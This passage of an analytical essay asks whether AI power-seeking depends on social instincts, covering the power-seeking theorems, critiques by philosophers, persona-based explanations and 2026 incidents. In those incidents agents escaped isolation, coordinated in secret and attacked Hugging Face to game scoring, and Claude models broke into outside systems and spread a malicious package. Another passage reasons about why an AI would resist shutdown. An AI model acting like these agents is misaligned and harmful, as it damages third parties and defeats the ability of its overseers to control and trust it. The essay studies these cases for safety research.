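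Bengio narrowed the dispute to whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values, the gap between what a machine pursues and what people want. LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid not to solve it, while Russell feared that some gap would always remain and that a powerful enough AI would exploit it. Bengio suspected that the two sides also differed in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not be when humanity's survival was at stake. Bengio was uncertain whether people could solve the problem. He also worried that someone greedy for power might deliberately release a dangerous AI, a risk the others had mostly left aside.

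By the end of the exchange, LeCun's case rested on good engineering and did not depend on whether AI has social ancestors. His most recent statements don't depend on it either. In *Learning Abstractions* he expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants who may be better than their supervisors at solving problems, "but we will still be their boss". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the AI agents that broke out of test environments this year did exactly what people had asked, and that the environments were badly designed. According to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24, he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction, because present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly.

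These reasons could all be correct without answering Russell's argument, because his coffee example describes a machine that does harm while carrying out its instructions. Present limits on AI are also weak evidence of what a more capable system would seek.

### What the theorems prove

Russell's example concerns one robot with one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* whether the result holds for most goals. They cited LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as if they were human.

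Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function sets the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could collect from there onward if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions and adjusted for the length of time.

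Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down must stay in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and one with nine states to choose from can expect 9/10. More options therefore mean more power, even though the definition of power doesn't involve rank or control over others.

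The central proof relies on symmetry. In a simple example, an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, shutdown receives the highest reward in only a quarter of the arrangements, so the agent does better by avoiding it in the other three quarters. With 100 possible final states, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

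In Pac-Man, for example, the game stays on a single "game over" screen once a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favor staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

This is a strong reply to the claim that only a human-like instinct could make an agent avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only optimal behaviour in idealised worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. They only conjecture that agents will gather resources at the expense of others. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many agents that do not act optimally, provided that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. This extension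 makes the theorems more relevant to real AI but does not show which goals training will produce.

### Counting goals is not predicting behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether we can learn much about any actual machine from such counts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If a machine values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to resist. Engineers also do not choose a machine's goals at random.

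To illustrate the problem, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most agents will choose to enter it. Either the danger is easy to remove, or a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

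This is a serious objection to counting possible goals, but it does little to weaken the coffee example. A robot that has to deliver coffee has no reason to choose Dreamland, because there is no coffee there. Its reason to stay switched on comes from a particular goal, and many of the tasks people want AI to perform also require the machine to keep running. It is unclear how strong that reason is compared with everything else the machine has been trained to value.

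Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, defends a more general version of the link between goals and power. He considers an agent with randomly chosen goals, and counts one position as more powerful than another if the agent could bring about every outcome available from the other position, plus some more. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves the agent's chances of achieving any goal it might have, as extra money or computing power roughly would, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

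The agent would even accept some risk to gain that power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one is worth 0.8, and failure is worth 0. An attempt that fails with probability p has an expected value of (1 − p) × 0.8, which is greater than 0.6 when p is below 25%, so the agent should try whenever the risk is below that level.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which makes power hard to compare. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a single gamble and going down leads to a choice between two. Yet an agent with random goals is as likely to go up as down. The gambles differ only in the odds of two outcomes, and going up gives the best odds of the first, so agents that prefer the first outcome go up and those that prefer the second go down. Tarsney concludes that the theory may often predict little unless we already know what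 the agent wants. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case people fear most.

Other philosophers accept only some of the supposed instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping their present desires. Thorstad notes that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but doubts that this favors disempowering humans, since a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even goal preservation, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue any goal it holds. This may show that changing one's goals is not irrational, but an agent that still has a goal can foresee that abandoning it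 would make achieving it less likely.

### From some power to total power

Even an agent that wants power might not want enough of it to threaten humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first does not imply the second, and neither implies the third. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

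Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

Neither Russell's robot nor the theorems establish the third claim. A robot could lock a door to protect a cup of coffee without trying to rule the world. How far it would go depends on how much it values its goal, what else it values, and how difficult or risky it would be to gain more power. A machine has more reason to keep seeking power if its goal is ambitious and has no natural end, such as making as much money as possible, than if its goal is a small errand.

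Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would pursue a badly worded goal to extremes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model, unlike the coffee robot, can understand what people leave unsaid in a request. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when it is pursuing a task and the harmful option is less obvious.

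### A mind without social instincts

Thorstad's example of the bank also points to a problem with LeCun's argument. Most people refrain from robbing banks partly out of concern for others, and that concern probably has social origins too. An AI that lacked a desire for rank because it had no social ancestry might also lack sympathy, guilt or any wish to be liked, which help make people safe to live with.

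The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this worry in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays that began in 2022. He divides the brain into parts that learn from experience and parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supply inborn drives. The learning parts can discover what makes other people suffer, but he argues that we care about their suffering partly because of inborn social drives. Engineers who copied the learning parts and left out those drives could produce something like a highly capable sociopath, able to predict and use people's feelings without being moved by them.

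Such a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "The issue is not malice, but indifference." Solitary predators are similar to a limited extent, since the suffering of their prey gives them no reason to stop.

One reply is that a mind without social instincts would also lack spite, envy and the wish for revenge, which cause much human violence. It would have no pride to defend and would not enjoy power over others. This is a real advantage and the strongest part of LeCun's argument. But lacking these emotions removes only some motives for harm. The coffee robot has none of them and still has a reason to disable its off switch.

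Another reply is that restraint doesn't require empathy. A chess program needs no respect for the rules to follow them, because its designers left it no way to make an illegal move. LeCun hopes to build guardrails of this kind, and told TIME that designing them would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But the rules of chess are complete and exact, while no one has written a complete definition of harm. People who obey the law also use sympathy and common sense in cases the law doesn't cover, and a machine with only guardrails would have neither.

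Byrnes's argument applies less clearly to language models, because they learn from human writing, which contains much moral reasoning. They may acquire habits of considerate behaviour without the drives that produced it in people. The argument is therefore strongest for AI that learns mainly by pursuing rewards, and weaker for systems that mainly imitate people. It becomes more relevant to language models as developers train them further by trial and error.

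Concern for others may also evolve in animals that don't live in groups. Orangutans and bears live mostly alone, yet mothers look after their young for years. Octopuses and cuttlefish are also mostly solitary, but their young usually get no care after hatching, and some cephalopods eat their own kind. An ancestry of parental care may matter more for kindness than an ancestry of hierarchy. AI has neither kind of ancestry, except through what people write or build into it.

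### Maternal instincts for machines

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He said that trying to keep a more intelligent system submissive was unlikely to work. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, because evolution has made her care about the baby. He did not claim to know how to build such an instinct but thought researchers should work on it.

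LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had proposed for years, and named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails AI would need. Despite their public dispute, both men want designers to supply drives that evolution supplied in animals. LeCun considers this a manageable engineering problem, while Hinton is much less confident. Byrnes has argued against LeCun's plans on the same ground, that nobody yet knows how to specify such drives so that a learning system would reliably acquire them.

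The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's comparison and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection has some merit, because mothers make many decisions for their babies, and adults would not want a machine to do the same for them. Maternal care is also selective, and some female mammals kill adults of their own species to protect their young. An AI with a similar instinct would have to direct it toward all of humanity, not only toward its owner or developer.

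Caring about people would not be enough to make a machine accept being switched off either. If it valued human welfare and expected to do more good by staying on, it would have the same kind of reason to resist shutdown as Russell's coffee-fetching robot, but a stronger one, because human welfare matters more than coffee. To accept shutdown, it would also have to value people's right to make that decision, or believe that they might know something it did not.

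## What present AI systems show

No AI system has ancestors that lived in groups, so AI might seem an ideal test of whether intelligence and dominance depend on social life. By 2026, the intelligence of AI systems was hard to dispute. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues had already noted in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) that large models performed at human level on a wide variety of tasks, especially those involving language. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described cybersecurity exercises in which a single model worked for about 10 to 34 hours and got into real computer systems.

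Neither test is clean, however, because these models learned from the writing of a highly social species.

### Culture without company

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing. In post-training, developers adjust the model to behave as a useful assistant, partly by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Pre-training resembles social learning, because the model acquires what people already knew. Rewarded problem-solving is closer to asocial learning, because the model tries different approaches and keeps those that work. The runaway growth in the cultural brain model also needed accurate copying and effective trial and error.

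Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call language models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". They mean that training gives a model much of humanity's cumulative culture at once. Humans live in groups, descend from ancestors that did, and have access to what others have learned. A language model has only the last of these, so it is strong evidence that an intelligent mind need not live in a group or inherit a brain that evolved in one. It is no evidence, however, that such a mind could do without culture.

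Game-playing programs come closer to testing that. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that neural networks have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without any examples of human play. However, these networks know nothing outside their games, and they learned by playing against themselves. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat self-play as a simple arms race. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win and so would never learn which moves were better, whereas a copy of itself is always a well-matched opponent. Humphrey's ratchet works similarly. But self-play differs from companionship, because the network has no lasting relationship with its opponent and no body of knowledge to learn from it.

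On present evidence, AI has depended on human culture for broad intelligence but not for narrow intelligence. This comparison concerns what a system needs to become intelligent once someone has built it. A defender of the necessity claim could object that social beings designed all of these systems. That fact is less informative because it would be true of any AI that people could build, so no AI could ever count against the claim.

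### Does further progress need other agents?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI will need social interaction to advance much further. A model that learns from a fixed collection of text can learn only what the text contains. A model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. An agent can produce new data by acting, but a lone agent tends to settle into whatever already works and then encounters nothing new. Training a model on its own output can worsen this lack of new data, because rare kinds of text gradually disappear.

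Other agents could prevent this stagnation by constantly changing the problem. Rivals learn to counter a successful strategy, crowding pushes some agents to try neglected resources, and companions pass on discoveries. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that these processes will together produce "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates opportunities for the next. Interaction has already helped AI master complex games. Developers working on the video game StarCraft II, for example, trained agents against several pools of opponents, each of which forced the agents to learn a different kind of strategy.

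According to the same paper, each process has had only partial success on its own. In two-player contests, skilled agents end up cycling among a few strategies, each of which beats another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents that learn by imitation cannot go beyond the behaviour in their data. When the paper appeared, systems of many agents had still not produced innovations that built on one another, so the proposal to combine all the processes was a conjecture.

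The double-slit example also weakens the argument, because the missing information came from an experiment, not from another mind. Likewise, a model can use a computer to test whether a proof is valid or a program works. A model that starts from human knowledge might therefore go beyond it without first developing a society of its own, although how far it could go alone is uncertain.

Evans and colleagues go further and argue that intelligence is inherently social even inside a single model. They report that the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason step by step, resembles a debate, with questions and corrections from different perspectives. When the researchers encouraged this style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Rewarding models only for correct answers also made their reasoning more conversational.

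This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it does not show that a mind needs company, because a model that gains from arguing with itself gets a benefit of discussion without a partner. The model may also have learned how to debate from human writing. If a model developed the same habit without being trained on any human conversation, that would be much stronger evidence that good reasoning has to take this form.

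Evans and colleagues also argue that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Comparisons of primate brains do not support so simple a claim, since diet and ranging matter too.

### Motives from human text

Language models that inherit human knowledge may also inherit human motives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, the best way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what sort of character it is playing.

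Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model began expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the training mentioned either. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts flaws into code is probably malicious, so the training made the model's character more malicious in general. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests to ask for insecure code, which meant that writing the same code no longer suggested a bad character.

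These results are a problem for LeCun's view that machines would want domination only if people built in the desire, because nobody built it into this model. The model's talk of conquest probably came from human writing, which contains many characters who want power, including some machines. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. But training can also select better traits. In a study they cite, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished model behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it worse.

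Talking about taking over the world is also very different from trying to do it. And the character may not explain everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe two rival views, one in which the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, and another in which it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. They are unsure which is closer to the truth. They also think much more post-training could create goals that don't come from any human character, although they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

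### What the OpenAI agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

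Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR used AI to classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
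| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

None of these categories describes a wish for rank or power over others. The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials is what one would expect if power is an instrumental goal, since access to more systems would help with many tasks. In this respect the agents resemble Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

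Some agents did direct others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. It gained this position without a contest, when the agent that had started the message board gave it its notes because it had the same task and far more computing budget left. One would not expect an agent that valued rank to give up a central role, although the first agent had little budget left and so had little to lose.

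Authority could also restrain the agents. When one agent considered emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, it first asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few stopped and none alerted a human. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

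Most surprisingly, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. METR found no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

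This complicates the prediction that agents will resist being shut down. The coffee robot resists shutdown because nobody else will fetch the coffee. An agent with thousands of copies pursuing much the same goal has less reason to preserve itself, since the others can carry on. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. Close kinship similarly favors cooperation among mole-rats and social insects, but unlike the agents, those animals evolved to help their relatives.

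The agents show that large-scale coordination does not require ancestors that lived in groups. Within days, they developed mailboxes, a division of labor and a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. However, they had learned from human writing, which is full of teams and rules, and one researcher told METR that they had received some training in collaboration, so they did not develop these practices from scratch.

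The incident is also mixed evidence on whether groups of agents are more capable than single agents. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But the agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they had found answers that would have passed, so most of their later work, including the attack, was unnecessary.

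### Reckless, but in the open

A second set of cases shows that AI models can cause harm while working alone. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

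It did find that the models recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning about whether their surroundings were real was biased. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

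Anthropic tested how much this belief mattered by restarting the model partway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew in its incident that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

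This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Even if the models concealed nothing, they may not have been fully candid. In later questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

The incidents also show why researchers should be careful with the reasons models give for their actions. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and it later said it should not have. METR's table of motives depends on the same kind of evidence. Its researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the model they used for the analysis had taken part in the attack. They could have missed a wish for power that the agents never wrote down.

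### Three explanations

The first possible explanation for these incidents is imitation of human text. The OpenAI agents appealed to fairness and to keeping promises, urged one another to make sacrifices, and treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to join in, as people do. But a model that learned language from people will probably describe its actions in human terms whatever causes them, so the wording is only weak evidence for this explanation.

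Training rewards could explain the behaviour without any human motive. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pursue a passing score by any available means. The OpenAI agents' preoccupation with the scoring program fits this well, and training in collaboration could explain why they helped one another. The evidence from Anthropic is less clear. Its researchers found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards, but the bias did not become more common as training continued. They could not identify a single root cause.

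The test conditions were also unusual. Developers had asked the models to attack computer systems, switched off some of the normal safeguards, and set some tasks with no legitimate solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, a faulty internet connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions. The conditions may explain when the behaviour appeared, but not why the models responded to them in this way.

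More than one explanation could be correct, so researchers would need to vary one factor at a time:

- To test imitation, they could train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer stories about ambition and group loyalty, then give them the same impossible task.
- To test the effect of rewards, they could compare copies of one model saved at different stages of training, and train some versions without rewards for collaboration or for passing tests.
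- To test the effect of the conditions, they could give the same model solvable tasks, clear limits and an easy way to report a problem to a human.

Some of this work has begun, including Anthropic's replays and the study of pre-training text, but the most important case may be impossible to study. METR could not run the research model behind most of the OpenAI attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate what motives drive the most serious incidents and how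 training and deployment produced them.

To test directly for a desire to dominate, which none of these experiments would do, researchers could offer agents authority over other agents that doesn't help with the task and uses up part of their budget. An agent that sought power only as a means to other goals should decline. If many agents accepted, and models trained on text with fewer ambitious characters accepted less often, the desire would probably have come from human writing. If those models accepted just as often, training rewards would be a more likely source.
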